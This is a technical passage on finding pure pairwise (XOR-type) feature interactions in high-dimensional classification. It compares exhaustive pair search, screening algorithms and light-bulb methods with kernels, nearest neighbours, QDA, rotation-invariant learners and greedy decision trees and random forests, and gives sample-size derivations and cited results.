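Defilippis, Dandi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Spectral Transitions in High-Dimensional Multi-Index Models*, worked through a close relative of the running example, in which the label is the sign of the product of two Gaussian features. Within each class, the two features then have a correlation of ±2/π, or about 0.64, as *Fundamental computational limits of weak learnability in high-dimensional multi-index models* (2024) calculates. Defilippis and colleagues obtained a threshold of π²/4, or about 2.47 samples per feature, which is 1/ρ² for ρ = 2/π. For one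 of their two methods, the squared overlap above the threshold is

1 − d/(nρ²)

At d = 1,000, ρ = 0.5 and n = 5,000, the squared overlap is only 0.2. Each of the two signal features still has a weight of about 0.32 in the leading eigenvector, while the weights of the 998 irrelevant features are typically about 0.03 and at most around 0.1. An analyst can therefore identify the pair from the two largest weights soon after the threshold is passed.

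PCA and the eigenvectors of M are rotation-invariant, which means that rotating all the data together rotates the eigenvectors and changes nothing else. A direction that involves two features is therefore no easier for them to find than one that involves all 1,000. For directions of the second kind, no method can do much better. Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from higher-order statistics, efficiently*, compared a class with variance 1 in every direction with a class that had variance 1 + β along one direction, with random weights on all the features. With n samples per class, no test can reliably distinguish the two classes when β is below √(d/n). (Their main model gives both classes the same covariance matrix, so even per-class PCA finds no difference.)

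In the running example, only two features carry the signal, so an analyst can look for a single large entry of M instead of an eigenvector. At n = 4,000, d = 1,000 and ρ = 0.5, the leading eigenvector is only starting to become informative even with the best weights, but M₁₂ is about 32 times the standard deviation of an irrelevant entry.

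## Testing every pair: the samples and computation needed

The most direct way to find an interacting pair is to compute all d(d − 1)/2 entries of M above the diagonal and look for the largest. Each entry tests one pair, so the signal has to stand out in a single number rather than in a direction that mixes all d features. The number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of d. The computation grows with d², and much research on interaction screening aims to reduce it.

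### Without label noise

At ρ = 1, the product x₁x₂ equals the label in every sample, so M₁₂ is exactly 1. The product of a wrong pair matches each label with probability 1/2 and all n labels with probability 2^(−n), even if the pair includes x₁ or x₂.

With d = 1,000 there are 499,499 wrong pairs, so the expected number of false matches is 499,499/2ⁿ. This is about 0.95 at 19 samples and 0.007 at 26. An analyst who looks for a perfect match in 26 samples will therefore find only the right pair more than 99 per cent of the time. An analyst who does not know whether the label is x₁x₂ or −x₁x₂ needs one more sample to be as reliable, because each wrong pair then has two chances to match.

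If δ is the acceptable chance of a false match, the general formula is

n ≈ 2 log₂ d − 1 + log₂(1/δ)

Doubling the number of features raises the number of samples needed by two. At δ = 1 per cent, 6,000 features need 31 samples and 60,000 need 38, both well within the size of a typical gene expression study. No method can do much better. Identifying one of the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 features takes 18.9 bits, and each sample's two-class label supplies at most one bit, so every method needs at least 19 samples.

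### With label noise

When labels are noisy, no pair matches perfectly, and the analyst has to compare M₁₂, which is close to ρ, with the largest of the noise entries. Each noise entry has a standard deviation of 1/√n. The largest of N independent standard normal draws is about √(2 log N) in size, where log is the natural logarithm. Here N is about d²/2, so the largest noise entry is about

√(4 log d / n)

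The true entry exceeds this when

n > 4 log d / ρ²

At d = 1,000 and ρ = 0.5, this gives about 110 samples. With that many samples, the true entry is only about as large as the largest noise entry, so a reliable test needs more.

A Bonferroni correction at the 5 per cent level gives each of the 499,500 tests a level of 10⁻⁷, which requires an entry at least 5.33 standard deviations from zero. The true entry varies slightly less than the others, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²)/√n, or 0.87/√n. For a 90 per cent chance of passing, n must satisfy

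ρ√n = 5.33 + 1.28 × 0.87 = 6.44

so n is 166, or roughly 170. The table gives rounded results of the same calculation for other cases.

| Features d | Number of pairs | n at ρ = 0.6 | n at ρ = 0.5 | n at ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 80 | 120 | 800 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 110 | 170 | 1,100 |
| 10,000 | 50 million | 140 | 210 | 1,400 |
| 60,000 | 1.8 billion | 160 | 240 | 1,600 |

The required sample size depends far more on the signal strength, ρ, than on the number of features. Going from 100 features to 60,000 doubles it, while lowering ρ from 0.5 to 0.2 multiplies it by more than six. A study of 100 patients and 6,000 genes could find a pair with ρ of about 0.7 or more. At ρ of about 0.7, the best classifier mislabels 15 per cent of new cases.

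The correction for multiple tests also requires fewer extra samples than one might expect. An analyst who already suspected the right pair would need 38 samples to confirm it at ρ = 0.5. Searching half a million pairs takes a little over four times as many, which is less than twice the number needed to search for a main effect of the same size.

The search over pairs is also close to the best that any method can do. At ρ = 0.5, each label carries at most 0.19 bits about the correct pair, so a method that nearly always identifies the pair needs at least 100 samples. For small ρ, this lower limit is itself close to 4 log d/ρ². The data are sufficient to identify the pair at 170 samples, but an eigenvector of M would need at least 4,000 to show any trace of it, and most classifiers also need far more than 170 to find it.

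### Correcting for half a million tests

Without a correction, testing every pair among 1,000 features at the 5 per cent level would report about 25,000 false pairs. Bonferroni corrections are often too strict because the tests overlap, but the correction is barely stricter than necessary in the running example, where the noise entries of M are uncorrelated with one another. Controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false pairs among those reported, would not help, because with a single true pair the usual procedure applies the same threshold as Bonferroni.

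The normal approximation is less accurate with continuous features, because the product of two normal variables has heavier tails than a coin flip. In the Gaussian version at r = 0.5, the calculation above gives about 180 samples, but the chance of a false alarm at its threshold is about 12 per cent instead of 5. A permutation test avoids this problem and also allows for correlations between features. The analyst shuffles the labels and recomputes the largest entry of M many times, then uses the 95th percentile of those values as the threshold.

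Main effects cause a different kind of error. Suppose x₄ has a main effect, and x₃ is irrelevant but unbalanced. Then the expected value of y·x₃x₄ is the mean of x₃ times the correlation between x₄ and the label. If these are 0.2 and 0.5, the entry M₃₄ tends to 0.1, although the two features do not interact. With enough samples, every unbalanced feature would seem to interact with x₄.

Echarghaoui and Tibshirani (2025), in *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling*, deal with this by fitting a small regression for each pair. Their screening step, TripletScan, regresses the outcome on xⱼ, xₖ and the product xⱼxₖ, and records the p-value of the product's coefficient. The two single-feature terms account for any main effects of that pair. The running example has no main effects, so the coefficient is essentially the entry Mⱼₖ.

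TripletScan sorts the p-values and looks for a gap between a few very small ones and the rest, rather than comparing each with a fixed threshold. The simpler version cuts at the largest gap on a logarithmic scale, so it always returns at least one pair, even from pure noise. A second version, which Echarghaoui and Tibshirani call normalised, multiplies the rth gap by r and returns pairs only if the largest rescaled gap passes a threshold. If the tests are independent and there is no signal, the rescaled gaps all follow the same exponential distribution, so the threshold can be set to keep the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent.

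The normalised rule is stricter than Bonferroni when there is only one pair to find. With 499,500 pairs, the smallest p-value must be about 10 million times smaller than the next smallest. In the running example at ρ = 0.5, the normalised rule needs about 270 samples for 90 per cent power, compared with 170 for Bonferroni.

Echarghaoui and Tibshirani simulated a continuous outcome with 80 to 400 features and 100 to 1,000 samples. Some designs had only interactions, some only main effects, and some both. They compared TripletScan, followed by a sparse regression, with two older methods. Glinternet fits all pairs together under a penalty that brings in main effects along with their interactions. Sprinter fits the main effects first and then ranks every product by its correlation with the residual. The table shows averages over the designs.

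| Method | True interactions found | False share of selected interactions | Interactions selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glinternet | 49% | 71% | 6,158 |
| Sprinter | 6% | 91% | 20 |
| TripletScan, largest gap | 20% | 60% | 4 |
| TripletScan, normalised gap | 19% | 20% | 5 |

The share of true interactions found was low mostly because the samples were too small. In the designs with both kinds of effect, six pairs shared half the signal. When signal and noise had equal variance and the features were independent, each pair's product had a correlation of about 0.2 with the outcome. A Bonferroni test would need around 900 samples to find such a pair among 400 features, but the simulations with 400 features had 100 or 300. Glinternet found more of the true pairs by selecting many more pairs, thousands of them false.

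### Searching without checking every pair

Computing M for 1,000 features and 170 samples takes about 85 million multiplications, which a laptop does in well under a second. The cost becomes a problem in genetics. Xie, Xu and Xu (2018), in *A New Coding-based Algorithm for Finding Closest Pair of Vectors*, put the number of common single-letter DNA variants in humans at 10 to 11 million. With 10 million features the sample size at ρ = 0.5 only doubles, to about 330, but the number of pairs grows a hundred-million-fold, to 5 × 10¹³. (For interactions of higher order, the number of combinations grows faster still.)

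Faster searches turn the problem into finding the two most similar columns in a large collection. They multiply every feature column by the labels, so that column k becomes zₖ = y·xₖ. If y = x₁x₂, then z₂ = x₁. With label noise, z₂ and x₁ agree in a fraction (1+ρ)/2 of the samples, while columns from a wrong pair agree in about half.

Computer scientists have studied this as the light bulb problem, which Leslie Valiant posed in 1988. The task is to find, among many bulbs that blink at random, the two that tend to blink together. *A Faster Algorithm Enumerating Relevant Features over Finite Fields* (2019) notes that comparing all pairs solves the problem. It states its own result for at least order log d/ρ² observations, the same order as the sample size above.

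The running time of the first faster algorithm, by Paturi, Rajasekaran and Reif, grows roughly as d^(2 − log₂(1+ρ)), according to Xie and colleagues. The exponent is 1 at ρ = 1, 1.42 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.86 at ρ = 0.1, so the saving nearly disappears for weak signals. Gregory Valiant later found an algorithm whose exponent, 1.62, does not depend on ρ, and others reduced it to 1.58. *An Illuminating Algorithm for the Light Bulb Problem* (2018) gives a simpler method with the same speed. However, these later algorithms use fast matrix multiplication, which in its theoretically best forms saves time only on enormous matrices.

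Thanei, Meinshausen and Shah (2016), in *The xyz algorithm for fast interaction search in high-dimensional data*, developed a practical version for statisticians. They use the noise-free running example to explain why a search that starts from main effects can fail. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick a few samples at random, say ten.
2. Find all pairs of columns xⱼ and zₖ that agree in every one of those samples. Sorting the columns by their pattern of values does this without comparing pairs.
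3. Compute the full entry Mⱼₖ for these candidates only, using all n samples.
4. Repeat with a new random choice of samples.

At ρ = 0.5, the true pair agrees in each sample with probability 0.75, so it passes step 2 with probability 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6 per cent. A wrong pair passes with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or 0.1 per cent. With 1,000 features, each round therefore leaves about 490 candidates. After 80 rounds, there is a 99 per cent probability that the true pair has been a candidate at least once. By then the algorithm has computed about 39,000 entries of M instead of all 499,500.

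Thanei and colleagues screened more than 10¹¹ pairs in under 280 seconds on a single processor core. They also proved that a common alternative, projecting each column onto a random direction with Gaussian weights, saves no computation compared with checking every pair. Faster screening doesn't reduce the number of samples needed, because the final check still compares a single entry of M with the noise in all the others.

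### Testing blocks of features

Arevalillo and Navarro use quadratic discriminant analysis to look for pairs of features that classify accurately, because a classifier can pick up patterns other than a change in correlation. With 2,000 features, fitting a classifier to each pair would take 1,999,000 fits, so they divide the features into 400 blocks of five and fit one classifier to the ten features in each pair of blocks. This takes 79,800 fits. They rank the block pairs by cross-validated error, which is the error on samples left out of the fit, and then test individual pairs of features within the best-ranked block pairs.

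The method assumes that the classifier can still detect two signal features when eight irrelevant ones are added. In simulations with 80 samples, Arevalillo and Navarro compared the error rates of blocks with and without a signal. The error rates overlapped by less than 5 per cent when blocks had fewer than ten features, and by more in larger blocks. They then hid a noise-free XOR pair among 198 irrelevant features, again with 80 samples, and used the search to narrow the candidates to a single pair of blocks.

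An overlap of 5 per cent is less reassuring when there are 79,800 pairs of blocks to compare. If the error rates are roughly normal, a typical signal pair lies 3.3 standard deviations below the average noise pair, and about 40 noise pairs would have even lower error rates by chance. With 200 features there are only 780 pairs of blocks, and the expected number of such noise pairs is less than one.

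Block search also saves less computation than one would expect from the number of fits. A covariance matrix for ten features contains 45 pairs, so 79,800 fits compute about 3.6 million pairwise products, more than the 2 million in M. The saving comes from repeating cross-validation fewer times. For a noise-free XOR among 200 features, 21 samples would be enough to search for the pair whose product of signs perfectly matches the labels.

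### Testing transformed features for a difference in variance

Another approach is to transform the features so that the interaction becomes a main effect, then test d features instead of d²/2 pairs. In *Innovated interaction screening for high-dimensional nonlinear classification*, Fan, Kong and colleagues (2015) obtain such a transformation from the precision matrix, the inverse of a class's covariance matrix.

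They multiply every sample by the precision matrix of one class. In the Gaussian version of the running example, using class +1, the first feature becomes

z₁ = (x₁ − r·x₂) / (1 − r²)

while irrelevant features stay as they were. At r = 0.5, z₁ has variance 1.33 in class +1 and 3.11 in class −1. A variance test on each transformed feature can then find features 1 and 2, and repeating the procedure with the other class's precision matrix catches interacting features that the first transformation misses. If both matrices were known, about 340 samples would be enough to find feature 1 among 1,000 with 90 per cent power.

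In practice the analyst must estimate these matrices, and for an interaction-only signal the estimation still involves a search over pairs. The precision matrix of class +1 has one non-zero entry above the diagonal, for features 1 and 2. If the estimate misses that entry, the transformation leaves x₁ unchanged, and x₁ has the same variance in both classes.

Fan and colleagues proved that their screening keeps all the interacting features with high probability, even when the number of features grows exponentially with a power of the sample size n. The proof assumes that the features are not heavy-tailed, that each row of the precision matrices has few non-zero entries, and that the variances differ enough after the transformation. It also requires an accurate enough estimate of each matrix. In a simulation with three interacting features and no main effects, two linear classifiers each misclassified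 about 50 per cent of cases. The full procedure misclassified 26 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for a classifier given the set of features that mattered.

### Cross-leverage scores

Teschke, Ickstadt and Munteanu (2024), in *Detecting Interactions in High‐Dimensional Data Using Cross Leverage Scores*, also compute one score per feature. They treat the label as an extra column of the data and compute the matrix that projects onto the space spanned by the samples. A feature's cross-leverage score is the matrix entry for that feature and the label. The calculation uses all the features together without listing pairs, and approximations make it feasible for millions of features.

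The main simulation had 120 samples, two interacting DNA variants and 1,998 irrelevant ones. Keeping the 575 features with the highest scores retained both interacting variants in the median data set. But the interaction was an AND rule, in which the outcome had a probability of about 0.95 when both variants were present and 0.3 otherwise. If half the samples carry each variant, the outcome occurs in about 62 per cent of those with the first variant and 30 per cent of those without it. This is a large main effect, and ordinary correlation with the outcome found the variants just as well.

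The scores would not identify the pair in the running example. Teschke and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the data, each score is close to the feature's coefficient in a least-squares fit. A linear fit gives the signal features no systematic weight. When there are many more independent features than samples, the score is roughly proportional to the average of y·xⱼ, the same one-feature score that fails when used as a filter. Keeping 575 of 2,000 features would then keep both features of the pair about 8 per cent of the time.

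Teschke and colleagues also give an example with 16 samples and 60 features, in which two interacting features have exactly zero correlation with the label. Choosing the 45 features with the highest cross-leverage scores kept both in the median data set, while choosing by correlation kept neither. However, a random choice of 45 features would include both 56 per cent of the time, so it would also keep both in the median data set. Choosing by correlation did worse than chance because the example fixes the two features' correlations at zero, which ranks them below almost every noise feature.

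### A kernel objective with one weight per feature

Liu and Ruan (2020), in *A Self-Penalizing Objective Function for Scalable Interaction Detection*, use a score that responds to pure interactions without listing feature pairs. They give each feature a nonnegative weight βⱼ and use these weights to measure the distance between two samples. For binary features, this distance can be the sum of the weights of the features on which the samples differ. The objective F compares the values of a function of this distance, such as −e^(−distance), for pairs of samples from different classes with its values for pairs from the same class. Gradient ascent adjusts the weights to maximize F, and the method selects the features whose weights remain positive.

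In the running example, this objective has a simple form:

F = (ρ²/2) · (1 − e^(−β₁)) · (1 − e^(−β₂)) · ∏ⱼ₌₃…d (1 + e^(−βⱼ))/2

The last product explains the word "self-penalizing" in the title. Any weight on an irrelevant feature reduces F, so gradient ascent pushes that weight towards zero without an added penalty. *On the Self-Penalization Phenomenon in Feature Selection* (2021) shows in general that the size of this push depends on F. When the signal features still have small weights, F is tiny and the push is weak, so Liu and Ruan add an explicit penalty in high dimension.

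The first two factors make the pair hard to find. The benefit of raising β₁ is proportional to 1 − e^(−β₂), which is close to zero while β₂ is small. If every weight starts at 1/d, the slope of F along β₁ is only about 0.3ρ²/d. By contrast, the slope for a feature with a main effect does not shrink as d grows.

Liu and Ruan allow for sampling error of order √(log d/n) in each slope. For fixed ρ, the signal exceeds this error when n is of order d² log d, and they prove that this many samples are enough to recover a pure pair. Their method needs only about log d samples for main effects and for hierarchical interactions. At d = 1,000, d² log d is about 7 million, before constant factors, while a search over pairs needs 26 samples without label noise. The proof assumes that the irrelevant features are independent of the signal features. Without that assumption, the method is not guaranteed to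 avoid selecting irrelevant features.

The guarantee may be pessimistic. Liu and Ruan tested XOR with normally distributed features, using 1,000 samples and up to 200 features, and trained a small neural network on the features each method selected. The network did best with the kernel method's features, although d² log d at 200 features is about 212,000, far more than the 1,000 samples used.

More computation reduces the number of samples needed. If gradient ascent starts with a large weight on feature 2, the slope along β₁ no longer shrinks with d, and feature 1 is as easy to find as if it had a main effect. The analyst doesn't know which feature to start from, but can try each in turn. Liu and Ruan show that with about d starting points, order log d samples are enough to find a pair. Each run takes computation proportional to d, so the total is proportional to d², the same as for testing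 every pair.

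## Nearest neighbours, kernels, discriminant analysis and decision trees

A search over pairs needs only about 170 samples at d = 1,000 and ρ = 0.5 because it tests each entry of M separately. Nearest neighbours, kernel methods and quadratic discriminant analysis instead combine all the features in every prediction, so the 998 irrelevant features add noise to every prediction. Decision trees choose each split by scoring one feature at a time, and these scores carry no information about the pair.

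### Distances between samples

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new case the label of the closest training sample. With binary features, the distance can be the number of features on which two samples differ. The mean distance is d/2 whether or not the samples share a class, for the same reason that plots based on distances fail. At ρ = 1, two samples from opposite classes always differ on exactly one of the two signal features, while two from the same class differ on neither or both, equally often.

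Only the spread of the distances differs, with a standard deviation at d = 100 of 5.05 within a class and 4.95 between classes. *Theoretical properties of distance distributions and novel metrics for nearest-neighbor feature selection* reports that distances between samples are nearly normal in most of the gene expression data it examines, and suggests that departures from normality could indicate interactions. The running example shows no such departure, because the distances over all pairs of samples have the same binomial distribution at every ρ.

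The slightly wider spread within a class gives the nearest neighbour a small advantage. Suppose two samples differ on k features. Any k of the d features are equally likely to be the ones that differ, so at ρ = 1 the two samples belong to the same class with probability

P(same class) = [k(k − 1) + (d − k)(d − k − 1)] / [d(d − 1)]

The first term counts the cases in which both signal features differ, and the second those in which neither does. If the distance is z standard deviations from its mean, the formula becomes

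P(same class) = 1/2 + (z² − 1) / (2(d − 1))

With 1,000 samples and 100 features, the nearest neighbour typically differs from the new case on about 34 features, which is 3.2 standard deviations below the mean of 50. One-neighbour classification is then about 55 per cent accurate. With 1,000 samples and 1,000 features, it is 50.5 per cent accurate. Label noise multiplies the advantage over chance by ρ², because it affects both the neighbour's label and the new case's. At ρ = 0.5, accuracy with 100 features therefore falls from 55 to about 51 per cent.

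More samples bring the nearest neighbour closer, but very slowly. With a million samples and 100 features, it still differs from the new case on about 26 features, and accuracy is 61 per cent. For 75 per cent accuracy, it can differ on at most about 15, which requires about 20 trillion samples. The number of samples needed for 75 per cent accuracy grows roughly as 2^(0.4d), where d is the number of features.

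Letting several neighbours vote improves accuracy because each neighbour's label carries a little information and the errors partly cancel. In the running example, polling roughly the nearest 5 per cent of the samples works best. With 1,000 samples and 100 features, that is about 50 neighbours, and it raises accuracy from 55 to 60 per cent. At ρ = 1, the vote reaches 84 per cent accuracy when n is about 1.7d², or 1.7 million samples for 1,000 features.

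The formula also depends on z only through z², so a sample unusually far from the new case is as likely to share its class as one unusually close. If a sample differs from the new case on every feature, both signal features have the opposite sign, so their product is the same. A nearest-neighbour vote leaves out these distant samples and therefore loses half the useful evidence.

### Scoring a new case with all of M

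A kernel method also compares a new case with every training sample, but it uses all of them. It computes a similarity between the new case and each sample, multiplies it by a weight for that sample, and predicts the sign of the total. For a quadratic kernel, the similarity is the square of the inner product xᵢ·x, which is the sum of the products of matching features. The simplest version uses the labels themselves as weights:

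(1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)² = Σⱼ Σₖ Mⱼₖ xⱼ xₖ

The left side is a vote in which each sample's weight grows with z², so near and far samples both count. The right side is the sum over every entry of M, described in the first section. The diagonal entries add the same constant to every score, which the classifier's threshold can absorb, and each off-diagonal entry appears twice. The classifier therefore only needs the sum of Mⱼₖxⱼxₖ over the d(d − 1)/2 pairs.

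The correct pair contributes about ρx₁x₂ to this sum. Each of the other pairs, roughly d²/2 of them, contributes noise with standard deviation 1/√n. These contributions are uncorrelated, so their sum has a standard deviation of about

√(d²/2) · 1/√n = d/√(2n)

For the signal to be as large as the noise, n must be

n = d²/(2ρ²)

which is two million at d = 1,000 and ρ = 0.5. The table shows how slowly the score improves before then.

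| Samples n | Signal divided by noise | Score has the sign of x₁x₂ | New cases labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 0.009 | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| 4,000 | 0.045 | 51.8% | 50.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.22 | 58.8% | 54.4% |
| 2,000,000 | 1 | 84.1% | 67.1% |
| 8,000,000 | 2 | 97.7% | 73.9% |

No classifier can label more than 75 per cent of new cases correctly at this ρ. A search over pairs needs only 170 samples to pick out M₁₂, but the classifier gives it the same importance as each of the other 499,499 pairs.

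Choosing the weights more carefully changes the constant but not the dependence on d². A support vector machine, for example, chooses sample weights that maximise the margin between the training classes. Least squares on all the products recovers the rule exactly at ρ = 1 once it has 499,500 samples, one for each unknown coefficient.

No choice of weights can avoid this, because the score is always a combination of n functions of x, one for each training sample, which the kernel fixes without using the labels. The products xⱼxₖ are 499,500 uncorrelated functions, each with variance 1, and combinations of n functions can explain at most n units of their total variance. Averaged over pairs, this is at most a fraction n/499,500 of a product's variance, or 0.8 per cent with 4,000 samples. A kernel could do better on features 1 and 2 only by favouring them from the start and doing worse on other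 pairs.

### Proofs of the d² requirement

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, proved a precise version of this for data spread evenly over a sphere. Their result covers every kernel whose value depends only on the inner product of two samples, including the quadratic kernel and, on a sphere, the Gaussian kernel. If n is at most d^(2−δ) for some fixed δ > 0, then for large d the squared error of any such method is at least that of the best linear function. This bound holds even if someone who knows the true rule chooses the weights. For the rule x₁x₂, the best linear function is zero, so the method does no better than predicting zero every time. Once n exceeds d^(2+δ), kernel ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) learns the quadratic part of the rule under some conditions on the kernel.

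In *Regularization Matters*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied the neural tangent kernel, which describes a very wide neural network whose weights barely change during training. They proved that with up to d² samples, any classifier built from this kernel almost always misclassifies at least a fixed fraction of new cases, however large d is. They explain that the kernel corresponds to infinitely many random features. With limited data, a combination of the training samples must rely mainly on those features and not on the few informative ones.

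The constant in this result need not be near one half. At n = d² and ρ = 1, the simple quadratic score above would be right about 92 per cent of the time. Unlike the running example, Wei and colleagues' data place class +1 at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in the plane of the two signal features and class −1 at (0, 1) and (0, −1), which is an XOR square rotated by 45 degrees. This rotation gives each signal feature a main effect, since x₁ is zero in one class and ±1 in the other, and a test for a difference in variance would find it with few samples. The kernel cannot use this effect because it depends only on inner products, which the rotation does not change.

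### What quadratic discriminant analysis must estimate

Quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA) suits the Gaussian version of the running example, but it must estimate a full covariance matrix for each class. With 1,000 features, each matrix has 500,500 distinct entries. Only one of these entries, the covariance of features 1 and 2, differs between the classes.

QDA's score uses the difference between the inverses of the two estimated class covariance matrices. When each class has far more samples than features, both matrices are close to the identity, so the difference between their inverses is approximately minus the difference between the matrices. For equal classes, the difference between the matrices is 2M, apart from small corrections for the means. QDA therefore gives nearly the same score as the quadratic kernel and also needs about d²/(2r²) samples, or two million at r = 0.5.

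With fewer samples, inverting the covariance matrices also amplifies noise. If each class has 2,000 samples for 1,000 features, the smallest eigenvalue of its sample covariance matrix is about 0.09, although the true value is at least 0.5. The inverse gives the corresponding direction, which is mostly noise, about 12 times the weight it would have in the identity matrix. With fewer samples than features, the inverse does not exist.

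Adding a constant to the diagonal makes the covariance matrix invertible but leaves the noise in half a million covariances. Setting all the covariances to zero removes both the noise and the signal. QDA works well with few features. For ten features, d²/2 is only 50, which helps explain why Arevalillo and Navarro could use QDA to search blocks of ten features with 80 samples.

### A limit for every rotation-invariant method

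Nearest neighbours, the kernels above and QDA with full covariance matrices are all rotation-invariant. If we rotate the training data and the new case together, distances and inner products stay the same, and so do the predictions. Deriving a sample-size limit from this property goes back to *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004), although Kivinen and colleagues had proved a related result for the perceptron in 1995. Ng's list of rotation-invariant methods also includes the perceptron and neural networks trained by backpropagation from suitably random starting weights.

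Ng proved that every rotation-invariant method needs a number of samples at least proportional to d on some problem where the label depends only on whether one feature exceeds a threshold. A good feature-selection method needs only about log d. Rotation-invariant methods need more samples because, like PCA, they cannot favour the original axes. Interactions are not the cause, since the one relevant feature has a main effect.

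Glasgow's Proposition F.1 adapts the idea to XOR. It applies to the noise-free running example with the signal pair chosen at random. If d is large and n is at most d/log²(d), every rotation-invariant method has an expected error of at least 0.03.

The proof starts by grouping all 2^d possible new cases, putting two cases in the same group if they have the same inner product with every training sample. For any two cases in a group, some rotation maps one to the other and leaves the training data unchanged, so the method must give the whole group the same prediction, or the same set of probabilities.

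The next step shows that nearly every new case falls in a very large group when n, the number of training samples, is below d/log²(d). Each inner product takes at most d + 1 values, so the samples create at most (d + 1)ⁿ groups, which is tiny compared with 2^d. For at least a quarter of the possible signal pairs, such a group contains enough cases of both classes that any single prediction for the whole group is wrong at least 15 per cent of the time. Multiplying 0.25 by 0.15 gives 0.0375, and the bound of 0.03 leaves room for the few cases in small groups.

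The proposition rules out very low error but does not prove that these methods perform at chance level, and a method with 90 per cent accuracy would not contradict it. The range of n is also narrow at moderate d. With natural logarithms, d/log²(d) is about 20 at d = 1,000, fewer than the 26 samples that a search over pairs needs without label noise. At d = 60,000, d/log²(d) is about 500, while the search needs 38 samples.

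*Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) shows that when labels are noisy, rotation-invariant methods remain worse than simple alternatives even with more samples than features. *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (2020) considers noise-free labels that equal a single feature. In that setting, a rotation-invariant method trained on n samples of d-dimensional Gaussian data has an average squared loss of at least (1 − n/d)², a bound that falls to zero at n = d.

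*Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to classification. In logistic regression where only s of the d features matter, any rotation-invariant method has excess loss at least of order (d − 1)/n, while a simple method that favours the original axes achieves order s·log d/n. The proof uses the fact that a rotation-invariant method performs equally well on every rotated version of a rule, so it cannot beat the best possible predictor for a rule whose direction is random. These results are for linear rules, so they do not give a sample size for the running example.

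Rotation invariance alone does not explain the d² sample requirement for XOR. The leading eigenvector of M is also rotation-invariant, yet it starts to reveal the pair when the sample size is a few multiples of d, and gradient descent on a neural network needs only slightly more than order d samples. These methods use the labels to choose a direction before they predict, whereas a kernel method fixes its features in advance.

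A method that uses the same products but is not rotation invariant can need far fewer samples still. Ng proved that the number of samples needed by logistic regression with a lasso penalty grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant columns. Adding the 499,500 products as columns raises that logarithm from about 7 to about 13. The quadratic kernel uses the same columns but spreads its weight over all of them.

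### Why a tree cannot choose its first split

Decision trees are not rotation-invariant, because each split uses one original feature. The standard algorithm, CART (classification and regression trees), starts with all the samples in one node. It tries every feature, splits on the one that most reduces the variance of the labels, and repeats this in each of the two resulting nodes. For binary features, the reduction equals

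(variance of the label in the node) × (correlation between the feature and the label in the node)²

At the root of the tree, this correlation is zero for the signal features. Splitting on x₁ leaves equal shares of the two classes in both halves, so the split has zero gain. The first split is therefore a matter of chance, like the first step of forward selection.

Once the tree has split on x₁, the next useful split is easy to find, because x₂ now has a main effect in each half. At ρ = 0.5, about 85 samples in a node are enough for feature 2 to beat 998 irrelevant features nine times in ten. But every unhelpful split leaves fewer samples in each node. With 10,000 samples, only the first six splits on a path from the root leave nodes of at least 85. The chance that any of the six uses a signal feature is about 1.2 per cent, so the tree finds the interaction for about one new case in 80.

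Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. Earlier authors had described the problem informally, but the tree chooses its nodes using the same data that determine the later splits, which makes an exact proof difficult. For a new case, they bounded the probability that its path through the tree includes either signal feature:

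P(path includes feature 1 or 2) ≤ 2(log₂ n + 2)/(d − 1)

The proof compares the tree with two others, each grown after deleting one of the two signal columns, x₁ or x₂. When x₁ is deleted, the labels are independent of all the remaining features, so the tree picks features in random order, and a path with about log₂ n splits rarely includes feature 2. Likewise, a path rarely includes feature 1 when x₂ is deleted. On any path, the original tree makes the same choices as these two trees until it splits on a signal feature. Adding the two small probabilities gives the bound.

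At d = 1,000, the bound is 2.4 per cent with 1,000 samples and 4.4 per cent with a million. On a path without signal features, the tree is right half the time, so its accuracy with a million noise-free samples is at most 52.2 per cent. A tree would need more than 2²⁴⁷ samples to halve the squared error of a constant prediction. The result holds for any rule that scores each possible split from one feature and the labels in the node, whatever the stopping or pruning method.

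The problem is the greedy search, since a tree with two levels of splits can represent XOR exactly. Tan and colleagues proved that an algorithm that could find the shallow tree with the lowest training error would need only order log d samples. Greedy trees also need only order log d samples for most rules in which each term adds at most one new feature, such as x₁ + x₁x₂, where the main effect of x₁ supplies the first split.

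Small main effects help only when there are enough data to detect them. If a greedy tree can find the interaction only through a main effect of size α, its error remains substantial until n is at least of order 1/α². The one-feature tests in the table of unbalanced features depend on effect size in the same way.

### Random forests

A random forest averages many trees. Each tree uses a random resample of the data, and each split considers only a random subset of the features, so some trees begin with a signal feature. If every root feature were chosen at random, about one tree in a forest of 500 would start with feature 1 or 2 at d = 1,000. That tree could find the other signal feature, but it would have only one vote in 500.

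Tan and colleagues extended their bound to forests. With d = 1,000, a million samples and noiseless labels of ±1, a forest's squared error is at least 91 per cent of a constant prediction's. The forest could still classify usefully, because an average vote close to zero has a large squared error even when its sign is correct.

The difficulty remains when every split is chosen at random. The splits then do not depend on the labels, so the forest is a kernel method and the counting argument above applies. On average over pairs, the forest can explain at most a fraction 2n/d² of the variance of the product, even though it splits on the original axes.

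Forests can miss an interaction even with very few features if other features have main effects. Blum, Hiabu and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Variables unseen by Random Forests*, simulated six features, each uniform between 0 and 1, with the outcome

Y = 10(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5) + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆ + noise

The interaction accounts for about two thirds of the predictable variance, but only the other four features have main effects, so the trees split on those first. Blum and colleagues compared ordinary forests with two alternatives that can use pairs of features in a single step:

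- Random Split Random Forests first split a node on a random feature, then use the ordinary CART rule in each half. The algorithm tries several such two-step splits and keeps the one with the largest total gain.
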